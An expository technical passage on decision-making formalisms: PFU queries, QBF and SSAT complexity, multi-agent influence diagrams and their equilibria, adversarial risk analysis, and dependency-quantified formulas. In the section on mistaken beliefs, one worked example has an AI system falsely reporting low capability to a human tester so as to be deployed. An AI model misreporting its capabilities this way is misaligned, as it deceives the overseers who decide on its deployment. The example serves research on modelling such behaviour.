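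The argument also requires a query without free variables. If there are free variables, the answer is a table that may take exponential space to write down. With thirty free Boolean variables, for example, it has over a billion entries.

Pralet and colleagues show that bounded queries are as hard as anything in PSPACE by using the fact that QBF is PSPACE-complete. Any QBF is a query made up of maxima and minima, and a threshold of "true" turns it into a bounded query. An algorithm for bounded queries would therefore solve every QBF, and through QBF every other problem in PSPACE.

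The reason that QBF can express all these problems is a trick with midpoints. A computer with s bits of memory has 2ˢ possible memory states, so if it stops at all, it stops within 2ˢ steps. Let Reach(a, b, t) mean that it can get from state a to state b within 2ᵗ steps. Then

$$\text{Reach}(a,b,t) \;=\; \exists c\; \forall (u,v) \in \{(a,c),\,(c,b)\}\;\; \text{Reach}(u,v,t-1)$$

In words, there is a midpoint c such that the computer can complete each half of the computation in half the time. The "for all" lets a single copy of Reach cover both halves. Writing out each half separately would double the length of the formula at every halving, but with the quantifier each halving adds only a few groups of s variables. After s halvings, the formula has a length of roughly s² and describes a computation of up to 2ˢ steps.

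### Replacing an opponent with a coin

An influence diagram can be used to determine whether a quantified Boolean formula is true. Pralet and colleagues write that influence diagrams cannot represent these formulas because the diagrams have no minimum. This is correct if every "for all" has to appear in the diagram as an opponent's choice.

One can test whether a QBF is true by replacing every ∀ with a fair coin and asking whether the value is at least 1. All values lie between 0 and 1, so the average of two values, like their minimum, is 1 exactly when both are 1. Their maximum is 1 exactly when at least one of them is. Applying these facts to the prefix from right to left shows that the version with coins has the value 1 exactly when the QBF is true.

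An influence diagram adds its utilities, whereas a formula joins its clauses by "and". One can encode the "and" by giving each clause a utility of 0 if it is satisfied and −1 if it is violated. The expected total is minus the average number of violated clauses. It can reach 0 only if some policy satisfies every clause whatever the coins do, so the QBF is true exactly when the diagram has the value 0. For the agreement formula with the prefix ∃x ∀y ∃z, the coin disagrees with x half of the time and one clause then fails, so the value is −½ and the QBF is false. The diagram needs only one small utility table per clause.

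When the QBF is true, this method also yields a winning strategy, because a policy that never fails against coin flips never fails against an opponent. When the QBF is false, an opponent can make even the best policy against coin flips fail every time, so that policy has no advantage over others against an opponent.

The method works only with the highest possible threshold. Here is what happens to the agreement formula, with z still true with probability 0.7, when a fair coin takes the opponent's place:

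| Prefix | Opponent sets y | Fair coin sets y |
|---|---|---|
| y after x, before z | 0 | 0.35 |
| y before x and z | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The best decision can change too. Suppose the player may take a lottery ticket that wins with probability 0.4 instead of playing the game in the bottom row. The player should take the ticket if facing an opponent but play if facing a coin. A player who used the coin model against a real opponent would therefore play, and win with probability 0.3 instead of 0.4.

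A threshold of exactly 1 is also fragile. If an opponent can win only by finding one particular sequence of thirty moves, a false QBF has the value 1 − 2⁻³⁰ when coin tosses replace the opponent's moves, and simulated games would almost never reveal that it is false. Interactive proofs, in which a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier who tosses coins, can give a much larger gap. The theorem IP = PSPACE, which Fortnow cites in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), guarantees a dialogue of this kind for every QBF. Writing the verifier's checks as clauses gives an SSAT formula whose value is close to 1 if the QBF is true and close to 0 if it is false. So estimating an SSAT value even roughly is PSPACE-hard in general. But the variables of the new formula describe the dialogue between prover and verifier, not the moves of the original game.

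### Negation and thresholds inside the prefix

Fan and Jiang omit "for all" from their version of SSAT because "there exists" and negation can replace it. The minimum of a value is 1 minus the maximum of the opposite value. For example, an opponent who sets y before z is tossed can make the probability that y and z agree as low as 0.3. If the same agent instead tries to make them differ, it can achieve a probability of at most 0.7, and 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

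This is enough if the prefix contains only ∀ and random quantifiers. If it also contains ∃, negating the whole formula swaps ∃ and ∀, so both kinds remain. One would have to negate in the middle of the prefix, which ordinary SSAT does not allow.

Fan and Jiang's own extension goes further by adding a threshold quantifier, which can stand anywhere in the prefix and turns the value of everything to its right into 1 if that value reaches the threshold and 0 if not. Suppose the question is whether ∀y ∃x R z has a value of at least 0.4. The minimum over y reaches 0.4 only if the remaining value does so for both settings of y. One can therefore toss a coin for y, test the remaining value against 0.4, and require that the test succeed with probability 1. The test succeeds when y is true (0.7) and fails when y is false (0.3), so the answer is "no", which agrees with the minimum of 0.3.

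This replacement fails when chance events occur both before and after the opponent's move. The average over the earlier event then depends on the size of each minimum, but a threshold records only whether the minimum is large enough. Fan and Jiang prove that SSAT with threshold quantifiers is still PSPACE-complete, so the extra quantifier makes some problems easier to write down without moving the language into a higher complexity class.

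### What PFU queries cover

Pralet and colleagues prove that queries and bounded queries can express and solve a long list of existing problems:

- **Boolean formulas:** SAT, MAJSAT, E-MAJSAT, QBF, SSAT and XSSAT.
- **Constraint problems:** finding or counting solutions, minimising the cost of violated constraints, and problems with opponents or random variables. Integer linear programming with finite domains also belongs here.
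- **Planning:** finding a plan with at most k steps in a world where actions have certain effects.
- **Probabilistic models:** the usual questions about Bayesian networks, Markov random fields and chain graphs, with probabilities, possibility degrees or surprise ranks.
- **Decisions under uncertainty:** influence diagrams, and Markov decision processes with a finite number of steps, whether or not the agent can observe the state.

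The proof gives a translation for each item. For XSSAT with fair coins, a single constant function in the network, equal to (½)ʳ for r random variables, replaces the factor of ½ at each random quantifier, so each of these quantifiers becomes a plain sum. Each clause becomes a utility of 0 or 1, and the query multiplies these utilities.

In constraint problems with an uncertain "world", the agent decides either before or after seeing the world. Written as queries, these two versions differ only in their prefixes.

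Several of the formalisms look for the best policy as a whole, while a query optimises one decision at a time. Pralet and colleagues connect the two with a lemma. For a decision x made after observing z, and a rule δ that maps each z to a choice,

$$\max_{\delta} \sum_z u(\delta(z), z) \;=\; \sum_z \max_x u(x,z)$$

The best rule simply makes the best choice for each observation, so a query never has to compare whole rules with one another.

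Writing different problems in the same form can reveal that they are the same problem. Pralet and colleagues find that a Markov decision process with optimistic possibility degrees and finitely many steps is a fuzzy constraint problem, in which each constraint has a degree of satisfaction and a solution is rated by the lowest degree. Solving either one means finding the maximum, over all the variables, of the minimum of the local functions. Algorithms for fuzzy constraints therefore also solve these decision processes.

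Showing that a problem can be written as a query gives an upper limit on its difficulty, but often a loose one. A SAT problem is still in NP when written as a query, even though queries in general are PSPACE-complete. The theorem also doesn't imply that a general algorithm will perform as well as a specialised one. Pralet and colleagues concede that methods tailored to one formalism usually do better, though they mention planning as a case where a more general tool, a SAT solver, can outperform them.

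They also argue that for every formalism on the list, there is a problem that PFU queries can represent directly and the formalism cannot. The word "directly" matters because bounded queries with ordinary arithmetic are in PSPACE and QBF is PSPACE-complete, so one can translate any such query into a QBF of polynomial length. A QBF for the business dinner would contain variables for the digits of probabilities and the steps of an addition, and a reader would have trouble finding Peter's choice of wine in it. PFU queries keep the original variables, probabilities and utilities, and they return the value as well as a yes or no.

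Translating in the other direction, from a formula into a query of polynomial length, is not always possible. *Dependency Stochastic Boolean Satisfiability* (2019) gives each "there exists" variable its own list of the random variables it may depend on, so two partners can observe different random variables. It uses such formulas for problems in NEXPTIME, where checking a proposed solution can take exponential time. Unless NEXPTIME equals PSPACE, some of these formulas cannot be converted into an equivalent bounded query in polynomial time.

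## Agents with their own goals: multi-agent influence diagrams

In every query so far, each agent either raises or lowers a single shared utility. Most people have their own goals, which sometimes agree with the decision maker's and sometimes conflict. A multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) gives each agent a separate utility. Koller and Milch (2001) introduced MAIDs in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, and a journal article with the same title followed in 2003.

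### What a MAID contains

A MAID is an influence diagram in which each decision node and each utility node belongs to one agent, and chance nodes belong to none. The parents of a decision node are the variables whose values its owner knows when deciding. An agent's total utility is the sum of its own utility nodes.

Each decision has its own list of observations, so two agents can know different things. The standard MAID has no counterpart to the feasibility functions of a PFU network, so every option of a decision is always available.

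In a MAID, policies may be random. For each combination of observed values, a policy gives a probability for every option. Once all the agents have policies, each decision node has a probability table like a chance node, and the diagram becomes a Bayesian network. If π stands for all the policies together, agent i's expected utility is

$$EU_i(\pi) = \sum_{U \in \mathcal{U}_i} \; \sum_{v} P_\pi(v)\, U(v)$$

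where 𝒰ᵢ is the set of agent i's utility nodes and v runs over the possible values of U's parents.

In a small example, agent A can take a safe payoff of 3 or trust agent B with a project. If A trusts B, B decides whether to help. With B's help, the project succeeds with probability 0.75. A gets 8 if it succeeds, and 0 if it fails or B doesn't help. B loses 1 by helping and receives a bonus s from a sponsor if the project succeeds. B gets 0 if A takes the safe payoff or B doesn't help. The MAID has a decision node and a utility node for each agent, and a chance node for the project's success. An arrow runs from A's decision to B's because B knows A's choice when deciding.

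Trusting B is worth 0.75 × 8 = 6 to A if B helps and 0 if not. Helping is worth 0.75s − 1 to B.

### Equilibria and empty threats

A set of policies is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can gain by changing only its own policy:

$$EU_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) \;\ge\; EU_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every policy } \pi_i'$$

Here π₋ᵢ stands for the policies of all the other agents.

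If the bonus is 2, helping is worth 0.5 to B. A trusting B and B helping is then an equilibrium, and A gets 6. If the bonus is 1, helping is worth −0.25, so B would refuse and A takes the safe 3. A's own utilities are the same in both cases. If the bonus is exactly 4/3, B is indifferent and may help with any probability q. A then gets the larger of 3 and 6q, so A's equilibrium payoff can be anything from 3 to 6.

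There is a second equilibrium when the bonus is 2. B's policy is to refuse, and A's best reply is to take the 3. B gets 0 and can't gain by switching to "help", because A never trusts B. But the refusal is an empty threat, since B would lose 0.5 by carrying it out.

Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, remove such equilibria by adapting an idea from the game theorist Reinhard Selten. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the policies must form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, meaning every part of the game that can be solved independently. B's decision after A has trusted B is a subgame, and refusing is not B's best choice there. In the paper's example, two taxis choose in turn between an expensive hotel and a cheap one. If the first taxi stops at the expensive hotel, the second may threaten to follow, even though it would earn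 only 2 there and 3 at the cheap one. Only one of the three equilibria without randomising is free of such threats.

They also adapt a second test, the trembling-hand equilibrium, which requires a policy to remain a best reply if the other agents occasionally make mistakes. Suppose two governments decide at the same time whether to attack each other's computer systems. With the payoffs in their example, both attacking is an equilibrium, and so is neither attacking. The peaceful equilibrium fails the test because even a small chance that the other side attacks by mistake makes attacking the better choice.

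### Which decisions depend on which

To choose well, A has to know what B would do after being trusted. B doesn't need to know how A chooses, because B sees the choice itself. Koller and Milch call this dependence strategic relevance. Decision D relies on decision D′ if changing only the policy at D′ can make an optimal policy at D suboptimal.

A relevance graph has a node for each decision and an arrow from each decision to those it relies on. (Some papers reverse the arrows.) One can read these dependences off the MAID without knowing any probabilities or utilities. To test whether D relies on D′, one adds an extra parent to D′ that represents the policy there, then checks whether this parent could still affect any utility of D's owner that D influences, given the value of D and everything observed at D. If so, D relies on D′ for some choice of probabilities and utilities; otherwise, it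 never does. Testing all pairs takes time proportional to the square of the number of nodes.

Koller and Milch illustrate this with two neighbours. Alice wants to build a patio with a view of the ocean, but a tree in Bob's yard would block the view. She can poison the tree, which may make it sick. Bob can see whether the tree is sick, but not whether Alice has poisoned it, and he can pay for a tree doctor. Alice then sees whether a doctor has come, but not how the tree is doing, and decides whether to build. The tree may die during the winter.

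Bob's decision relies on neither of Alice's, because he can see the tree's condition and doesn't care what caused it. Alice's patio decision relies on Bob's even though she sees the doctor arrive, because she can learn something about the tree from the visit only if she knows when Bob would call a doctor. Her decision about the poison relies on both of the others.

This graph has no cycles, so one can solve the decisions in sequence, starting with a decision that relies on no other. The following numbers are invented. A healthy tree dies with probability 0.1 with or without a doctor. A sick tree dies with probability 0.8 without a doctor and 0.3 with one. The tree is worth 10 to Bob, and the doctor costs 2. The patio is worth 5 to Alice if the tree dies and −1 if it survives. Poison costs her 0.3 and raises the probability that the tree is sick from 0.2 to 0.9.

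1. **Doctor.** For a sick tree, a doctor saves Bob 0.5 × 10 = 5 on average and costs 2, so he calls one. For a healthy tree, a doctor achieves nothing, so he doesn't.
2. **Patio.** Alice now knows that a doctor's visit means a sick tree. Building is then worth 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.8. If no doctor comes, it is worth 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.4. So she builds only after a visit.
3. **Poison.** Alice expects 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.42 with poison and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 without it, so she poisons the tree.

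Each step is an ordinary decision problem for one agent, with all later results already computed. This works even though Alice and Bob have different goals and different information.

### Decisions that rely on each other

If two decisions rely on each other, neither can be solved first. In a game known as the battle of the sexes, two people choose separately between the opera and football. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) gives the first person a payoff of 2 and the second 1 if both choose the opera, 1 and 2 if both choose football, and 0 each if they choose differently. It is an equilibrium for both to choose the opera, and another for both to choose football. In a third equilibrium, each person picks their own favourite with probability ⅔ and has an expected payoff of only ⅔.

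A MAID can therefore have several answers, whereas a query has a single value. *Equilibrium Causal Games* (2026) specifies which answer is meant by including an equilibrium concept and a rule for selecting one equilibrium in its definition of a game.

Koller and Milch deal with cycles by putting decisions that rely on each other, directly or through other decisions, into one group. There are no cycles between groups, so one can solve the groups in order, treating each as a small game. Koller and Milch prove that the combined policies form a Nash equilibrium of the whole game if every agent remembers its own earlier decisions and observations.

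The savings can be large. In Koller and Milch's test problem, landowners on both sides of a road decide what to build as the road advances from north to south. Each has private information about the land and sees only the two nearest plots to the north. A decision relies on the plot opposite and the plot directly to the south, so each group contains two decisions. If every variable has three values, a game with four plots has a tree with 6,561 leaves, and a table of all combinations of deterministic policies would have 3⁶⁰ entries. They solved a game with 34 plots, whose tree would have 3⁶⁸ leaves, in an hour and 21 minutes.

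Koller and Milch left open how to use the structure inside a group. *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* (2011) later used some of that structure. Hammond and colleagues later published open-source software that finds subgame-perfect equilibria group by group and passes the groups with cycles to Gambit, a standard program for solving games.

Even so, the worst cases are hard. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott et al., 2023) studies whether one agent can get more than a given utility while the others' policies stay fixed. This problem is NP<sup>PP</sup>-complete, like E-MAJSAT in the previous section. Solving an influence diagram is PSPACE-complete in general, but the paper assumes that each decision has few parents, so an algorithm can write down a policy and check it. Finding an equilibrium with randomised policies is PPAD-hard.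 PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but no known polynomial-time algorithm.

### From a MAID to a query

Some MAIDs translate directly into a query with max, min and sums. Four conditions are sufficient:

- Every agent belongs to one of two camps.
- There is a single utility U that one camp wants to raise and the other wants to lower.
- The decisions come in a fixed order.
- Whoever decides knows all the earlier decisions and everything that earlier decision makers observed.

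The agents' utilities do not have to be identical. An agent with utility 2U + 5 makes the same choices as one with utility U, and an agent with utility −3U makes the same choices as one with −U.

The translation has five steps:

1. Turn the chance nodes into environment variables and copy their probability tables into P.
2. Turn all the decision nodes into decision variables and leave F empty.
3. Put U into the network and discard the agents' separate utilities.
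4. Write the variables in order: what the first decision maker observes, the first decision, what the second decision maker newly observes, the second decision, and so on. Chance variables that nobody observes go at the end.
5. Write max in front of the first camp's decisions, min in front of the second camp's, and a sum in front of the chance variables.

The value of the query is the expected value of U in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Working backwards from the last decision, each operator picks the same option as the deciding agent. Ties don't matter, because tied options give the same expected U. In the trust example with a bonus of 4/3, by contrast, B is indifferent between two options that give A very different amounts.

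With one agent in each camp, every Nash equilibrium gives the same value, by the minimax theorem. If a camp has several agents, some Nash equilibria may be worse. Suppose two partners get 2 each if both go left, 1 each if both go right and 0 otherwise. If the second partner's policy is to go right whatever the first does, the first does best to go right too, and neither can gain by changing policy alone. They get 1 each, although the query's value is 2. Subgame perfection excludes this equilibrium, because the second partner would go left if the first did.

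The trust example meets the conditions if B cares only about A's result. If B wants it to be as low as possible, the query is

$$\max_{\text{A's choice}} \; \min_{\text{B's choice}} \; \sum_{\text{success}} \;=\; \max\big(3,\; \min(6,\, 0)\big) \;=\; 3$$

If B wants it as high as possible, the minimum becomes a maximum and the value is 6. B's own utility gave the same two values with bonuses of 1 and 2.

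If B has a separate goal, one can use two queries instead of one. The first uses B's utility and maximizes over B's choice, with A's choice as a free variable, and its answer includes a policy for B. The second uses A's utility and takes B's policy as a probability table, so B's choice becomes an environment variable. With a bonus of 2, the second query gives 6. The same method works for any MAID whose relevance graph has no cycles, with one query for each decision, as long as there is a rule for breaking ties.

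### What goes wrong without the conditions

Consider first a game with three agents who divide 12 between them. A can leave with 3, in which case B and C get 4.5 each. If A stays, B chooses one of three divisions:

| B's choice | A gets | B gets | C gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Second | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Third | 6 | 5 | 1 |

The total is always 12, so whatever A gains, B and C together lose. B also competes with C, so B is not simply A's opponent. B picks the second division, so A should stay and gets 4. A query that minimizes over B's choice gives 3, and one that maximizes over it gives 6.

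The translation can fail with only two agents if they have separate goals. In the earlier dinner with a finite loss, Peter loses 20 if John comes and the restaurant serves fish. If the restaurant sees the guest before it picks the dish, the query's value is 26 with a maximum over the dish and −12 with a minimum. A restaurant that only wants to sell its fish serves fish to everybody, which gives Peter 0.6 × (−20) + 0.4 × 50 = 8. Serving fish helps Peter when Mary comes and hurts him when John comes, so neither a maximum nor a minimum describes the restaurant's choice.

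If the moves have no order, the agents' decisions can rely on each other even when their interests are strictly opposed. This happens in matching pennies, where neither prefix gives the true value of 0.

The last condition fails in many card games. Koller and Milch describe one in which the first player sees a card and decides whether to bet, and the second player sees only the bet. As a numerical example, suppose the card is high or low with equal probability. The first player loses 1 by not betting. After a bet, the second player can give up and pay the first player 1, or call. If the second player calls, the first player wins 2 with a high card and loses 2 with a low one. The first player's best policy is to bet on every high card and on a third of the low ones, which wins an average of ⅓ whatever the second player does. No prefix gives this value. The value is 0 if the card comes first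 in the prefix, because both players then know it, and also 0 if it comes last, because neither does.

### The minimum as a model of other people

A minimum is the right model for an opponent whose loss is the decision maker's gain. It can also be useful for modelling people with other goals, because it comes with the same guarantee as expectiminimax. If A follows the resulting policy, A's expected utility is at least the value of the query, whatever B wants or believes and even if B is irrational. The calculation already uses B's most harmful option at each decision, so any other choice gives A at least as much expected utility.

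The guarantee holds only on average over chance events, and only if the network lists everything B can do. If B could also steal the safe 3, the true guarantee would be lower.

But a guarantee can mean giving up a lot. In the trust example, A gives up 3 on average by playing safe if B would have helped. When the bonus is 2, refusing would lower B's payoff by 0.5, so using the minimum means assuming that B would accept a loss to hurt A. A also never finds out that B would have helped, because B never gets the chance.

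Let q be the probability that B helps. Trusting B is worth 6q and the safe payment is 3, so A should trust B if q is more than ½. Taking the minimum leads to the right decision when q is below ½, even if B is not hostile to A. If the safe payment were 0.5, A should trust B whenever q is above 1/12, and taking the minimum would lead to the wrong decision for almost any B.

Using a maximum for B's choice has the opposite fault. A's best choice is then to trust B, but A gets 0 if B refuses, so a maximum is a poor model of a colleague who is friendly but busy.

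Running both queries also bounds the expected utility A would get if it knew B's policy and chose the best reply to it. The value with the minimum is a lower bound, since A could always follow the cautious policy, and the value with the maximum is an upper bound, since B could do no more for A. In the trust example, the range is 3 to 6. The wider the range, the more A may gain from finding out about B.

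### Probabilities for the other side's choice

*Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (2020) describes adversarial risk analysis as a decision-theoretic alternative to game theory. The analyst advises only one side, assigns probabilities to the opponent's actions, and then maximises that side's expected utility. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis for First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2019), Brenda and Charles bid for the same item. A diagram of the whole game has a decision node for each of them. In the diagram from Brenda's point of view, Charles's bid is a chance node because she is uncertain about it.

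In a PFU network, this means turning the opponent's decision variable into an environment variable. The operator in front of it becomes a sum, and the query again contains only maxima and sums.

The probabilities come from a model of how the opponent decides. In the trust example, suppose A doesn't know B's bonus and considers all amounts between 0 and 4 equally likely. B helps if the bonus is above 4/3, which has probability ⅔. Trusting B is therefore worth ⅔ × 6 = 4, so A should trust B. In larger problems, the analyst randomly draws many possible utilities and beliefs for the opponent, finds the opponent's best choice for each draw, and counts how often each choice occurs.

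Supporters of this method raise three objections to game theory. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) cites criticism of game theory's cautious solutions and of its assumption of common knowledge. Common knowledge means that all the agents know the game, know that the others know it, and so on. In the trust example, A would have to know B's bonus. The *Overview* adds that in a game with several equilibria, each agent may follow a different one. In the battle of the sexes, one person may wait at the opera while the other is at the football, and both get 0.

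A minimum requires no knowledge of B's goals, so the objection about common knowledge does not fully apply to it. But it is the most cautious model, which makes it the most open to the objection of excessive caution.

The main objection is that the probabilities are guesses. *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) explains that the decision maker has to assume a mathematical form for the opponent's utility and beliefs. If A thinks the bonus lies between 0 and 2 instead of between 0 and 4, the probability of help falls from ⅔ to ⅓. Trusting B is then worth 2, so A should take the safe payoff of 3.

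Modelling an opponent can also lead to a regress. To predict Charles's bid, Brenda has to model his beliefs about her bid, which depend on what he thinks she believes about his. One solution is level-k thinking, which assumes that the opponent reasons only a fixed number of steps ahead. *Adversarial Graph Traversal* (2026) applies this to routing a convoy through a city during an insurgency, where an opponent can make routes worse. In its designed experiment, the traveller benefits from using adversarial risk analysis.

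A clever opponent may exploit the forecast. Suppose a player in matching pennies wins if the coins match and expects the opponent to show heads 60% of the time. The best response to that forecast is to show heads every time, for an expected gain of 0.2 per round. An opponent who works this out shows tails and wins every round, whereas randomising evenly would have guaranteed the player an average of 0. Supporters of adversarial risk analysis can correctly answer that a good forecast should allow for an opponent who reasons this way, but doing so brings back the regress.

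The choice between the two methods depends on how well the decision maker knows the other side. Someone who has worked with B for ten years has evidence about how often B helps, and taking the minimum would discard that evidence. A person protecting a network against unknown attackers has much less evidence, and the attackers can adapt to the defence.

A query can also combine a forecast with a minimum. Suppose A thinks B is hostile with probability 0.3 and friendly otherwise. The network can contain two decision variables for B, one for each type, and an environment variable that determines which one takes effect. The prefix takes a minimum over the hostile type's choice and a maximum over the friendly type's, and then sums over the types. Trusting B is worth 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 6 = 4.2, so A should trust B. If A had to decide again after B's move, this encoding would fail, because A would see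 both types' choices.

### Mistaken beliefs and imperfect memory

An equilibrium in a MAID also requires common knowledge. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) removes this assumption by giving each agent its own MAID and beliefs about the other agents' MAIDs.

In one example, a human tests whether an AI system reports its capability honestly. The capability is high with probability 0.1 and low otherwise. The human can observe it directly, and gets 1 for deploying an honest system, −5 for deploying a dishonest one and 0 for not deploying. The system gets 1 if the human deploys it and −1 if not. However, the system has the wrong model of the test, in which the human sees only the report and wants to avoid high capability.

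The system therefore reports low capability every time. When its capability is high, the human notices the false report and doesn't deploy the system. The system's expected utility is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8, while honesty would have given it 1, so this outcome is not an equilibrium of the real game. It isn't an equilibrium of the game in the system's model either, because there the human deploys every system that reports low capability.

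Foxabbott and colleagues argue that the usual equilibrium concepts give implausible results when beliefs conflict in this way. They propose limiting how deep the beliefs about beliefs go, then finding a best response at the deepest level and working upwards until every agent in the real game has a policy.

*Networks of Influence Diagrams* (2014) states that every MAID has at least one Nash equilibrium, but Fox and colleagues show that this can fail if agents forget and randomise separately at each decision. In their example, Bob plays matching pennies against Alice. He has to submit his move in advance and confirm it on the day, by which time he has forgotten it. If the two moves differ, he loses. Alice can exploit him if he always picks the same side, but if he randomises each time, his two moves often differ. The game has no equilibrium unless he can settle both moves with a single coin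 toss at the start. Every MAID has an equilibrium if agents can randomise in this way.

Some agents forget even whether they have already made a decision. In a well-known puzzle that Fox and colleagues also discuss, a driver passes two identical exits and can't remember at the second one whether there was an earlier one. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving on is worth 1. A driver who always does the same thing gets at most 1. Leaving with probability ⅓ at each exit gives

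$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 0 \;+\; \tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times 4 \;+\; \tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 \;=\; \tfrac{4}{3}$$

A PFU query can't describe this driver. The second exit would come after the first in the prefix, so by the no-forgetting assumption the driver would recognise it and get a payoff of 4.

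## Partners and opponents who see different things

In a linear prefix, every choice may depend on everything to its left. The value that a maximum or minimum picks for the k-th variable is a function of all the earlier ones:

$$v_k = f_k(v_1, \ldots, v_{k-1})$$

This holds for minima as well as maxima, so opponents learn everything too. A multi-agent influence diagram avoids this by giving each decision its own observations, but its solution is an equilibrium, and there may be several. If the agents form one team or two opposed teams, a single utility is still enough, and the language lacks only a quantifier whose value can be hidden from later decisions.

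### Two partners and two bits

Ann and Ben are partners. Ann sees a fair random bit x and answers with a bit a. Ben sees another fair bit y and answers with a bit b. Neither learns the other's bit or answer. They win if

$$a \oplus b = x \land y$$

where ⊕ is exclusive-or, which is 1 if its two arguments differ and 0 if they are equal. So Ann and Ben must give different answers when both bits are 1, and the same answer in the other three cases.

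Ann's policy consists of two answers, a₀ for x = 0 and a₁ for x = 1. Ben's consists of b₀ and b₁. To win every time, they would need

$$a_0 \oplus b_0 = 0, \qquad a_0 \oplus b_1 = 0, \qquad a_1 \oplus b_0 = 0, \qquad a_1 \oplus b_1 = 1$$

Combining the four left-hand sides with ⊕ gives 0, because each answer appears twice and cancels out. The right-hand sides combine to 1, so no pair of policies can satisfy all four equations. Ann and Ben therefore lose in at least one of the four equally likely cases. If both always answer 0, they lose only when both bits are 1, so their best possible chance of winning is ¾. Tossing coins doesn't help, even if they share the coin, because a random plan's chance of winning is an average of the chances of the fixed plans it mixes.

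For a query to let Ann see her bit, x must come before a, and y must come before b. Six orders of the four variables satisfy this. One of them is

$$\sum_x \max_a \sum_y \max_b \; \tfrac14\,[\,a \oplus b = x \land y\,] = 1$$

where the bracket is 1 if the equation holds and 0 if not. All six orders end with an answer, and whoever gives that answer knows both bits and the other answer, so they can always make the equation true. The value is 1 every time.

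Putting both answers before both bits describes partners who see nothing, and it gives the right value, ¾, only by coincidence. If Ann and Ben instead each had to repeat their own bit to win, they would always win with private observations, but this prefix would give ¼.

*Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with an opponent. Ann sees a fair random bit and announces a bit to everyone, truthfully or not. Her teammate Ben and their opponent Carl then each guess what she saw. The team wins if Ben is right and Carl is wrong. In any prefix in which Ann has seen the bit and Carl has heard the announcement, Carl's guess comes after the bit, so he knows it and the team wins with probability 0. In the actual game, the team can win with probability at least ¼, because Ann can announce something meaningless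 and leave both men to guess.

If only partners have private information, the query's value is an upper bound on the true value, since a team never does worse by knowing more. If information is hidden only from opponents, the query's value is a lower bound. With both kinds of hidden information, it can be too high or too low.

### Quantifiers with lists

A dependency quantified Boolean formula (DQBF) states separately what each choice may depend on:

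$$\forall x_1 \cdots \forall x_n \;\; \exists y_1(D_1) \cdots \exists y_m(D_m) \;\; \varphi$$

Each list Dⱼ contains some of the "for all" variables. The formula is true if there are functions f₁, …, fₘ, each using only the variables on its own list, that make φ true for every setting of x₁, …, xₙ. These functions are policies, though logicians call them Skolem functions. If each list contains the one before it, the formula is an ordinary QBF.

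*The QBF Gallery 2026* (Peyrer and Pulina, 2026) gives a small example in which y must be the opposite of a but may depend only on b. This formula is false, but it would be true if y could depend on every variable before it. The DQBF for the two-bit game is also false, because Ann and Ben cannot win in all four cases.

To get the number ¾, one needs dependency stochastic satisfiability (DSSAT), which replaces the "for all" variables with random ones. The value of a DSSAT formula is a maximum over whole functions:

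$$\text{Val} = \max_{f_1, \ldots, f_m} \; \sum_{\alpha} w(\alpha)\; \big[\varphi \text{ holds when each } y_j = f_j(\alpha \text{ restricted to } D_j)\big]$$

Here α runs over all settings of the random variables, and w(α) is the probability of α. In the two-bit game, Ann and Ben each have four possible functions, which makes sixteen pairs. The best pairs win in three of the four cases.

In a query, by contrast, the maximum can go inside the sum, because the best rule makes the best choice for each observation. Ann can't do this because she must give the same answer to x = 0 whether y is 0 or 1, even when the best answers differ.

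### From PSPACE to NEXPTIME

Bounded queries are in PSPACE because an algorithm can evaluate one branch at a time. Queries with separate lists are harder to evaluate because a choice in one branch fixes the choice in others, so the algorithm has to keep track of entire tables. If an agent sees thirty bits, its table has over a billion entries.

A "yes" answer still has a proof, but a very long one. *Dependency Stochastic Boolean Satisfiability* shows that DSSAT is in NEXPTIME by giving a nondeterministic algorithm that runs in exponential time. The algorithm guesses all the tables, goes through every setting of the random variables, adds up the probabilities of the successful ones and compares the total with the threshold. As with QBF, replacing every "for all" in a DQBF with a fair coin gives a DSSAT formula whose value is 1 exactly when the DQBF is true. Peterson, Reif and Azhar proved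 DQBF NEXPTIME-complete in 2001, so DSSAT is NEXPTIME-complete as well. NEXPTIME-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P equals NP.

The number of separate choices matters too. According to *Model Counting for Dependency Quantified Boolean Formulas* (2025), a DQBF with only two "there exists" variables is PSPACE-complete. To see why, we can treat each table entry as an unknown, like a₀ and b₁ above. Each setting of the "for all" variables links one entry from the first table to one from the second. This gives an enormous formula with at most two literals per clause, a type that can be solved quickly relative to its size. An algorithm can produce the clauses as it needs them, without storing the whole formula. With three choices, clauses can have three literals, as in general SAT. This method also only determines whether a team can always win. But Ann and Ben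 want to win as often as possible, and satisfying as many two-literal clauses as possible is NP-hard even for ordinary formulas.

### Splitting a choice to restore a single order

Cheng and Jiang, in *Lifting (D)QBF Preprocessing and Solving Techniques to (D)SSAT*, built the first DSSAT solver in 2023. It removes items from the lists until the remaining ones fit into a single order, then passes the result to an SSAT solver. To remove x from Ann's list, it replaces her answer with two variables:

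$$a = (\lnot x \land a_0) \lor (x \land a_1)$$

Neither a₀ nor a₁ depends on x, so both can go at the front. Ben's bit comes next, then his answer, and Ann's bit goes at the end, where he cannot see it:

$$\max_{a_0, a_1} \; \sum_y \; \max_b \; \sum_x \; \tfrac14\,[\,a \oplus b = x \land y\,] = \tfrac34$$

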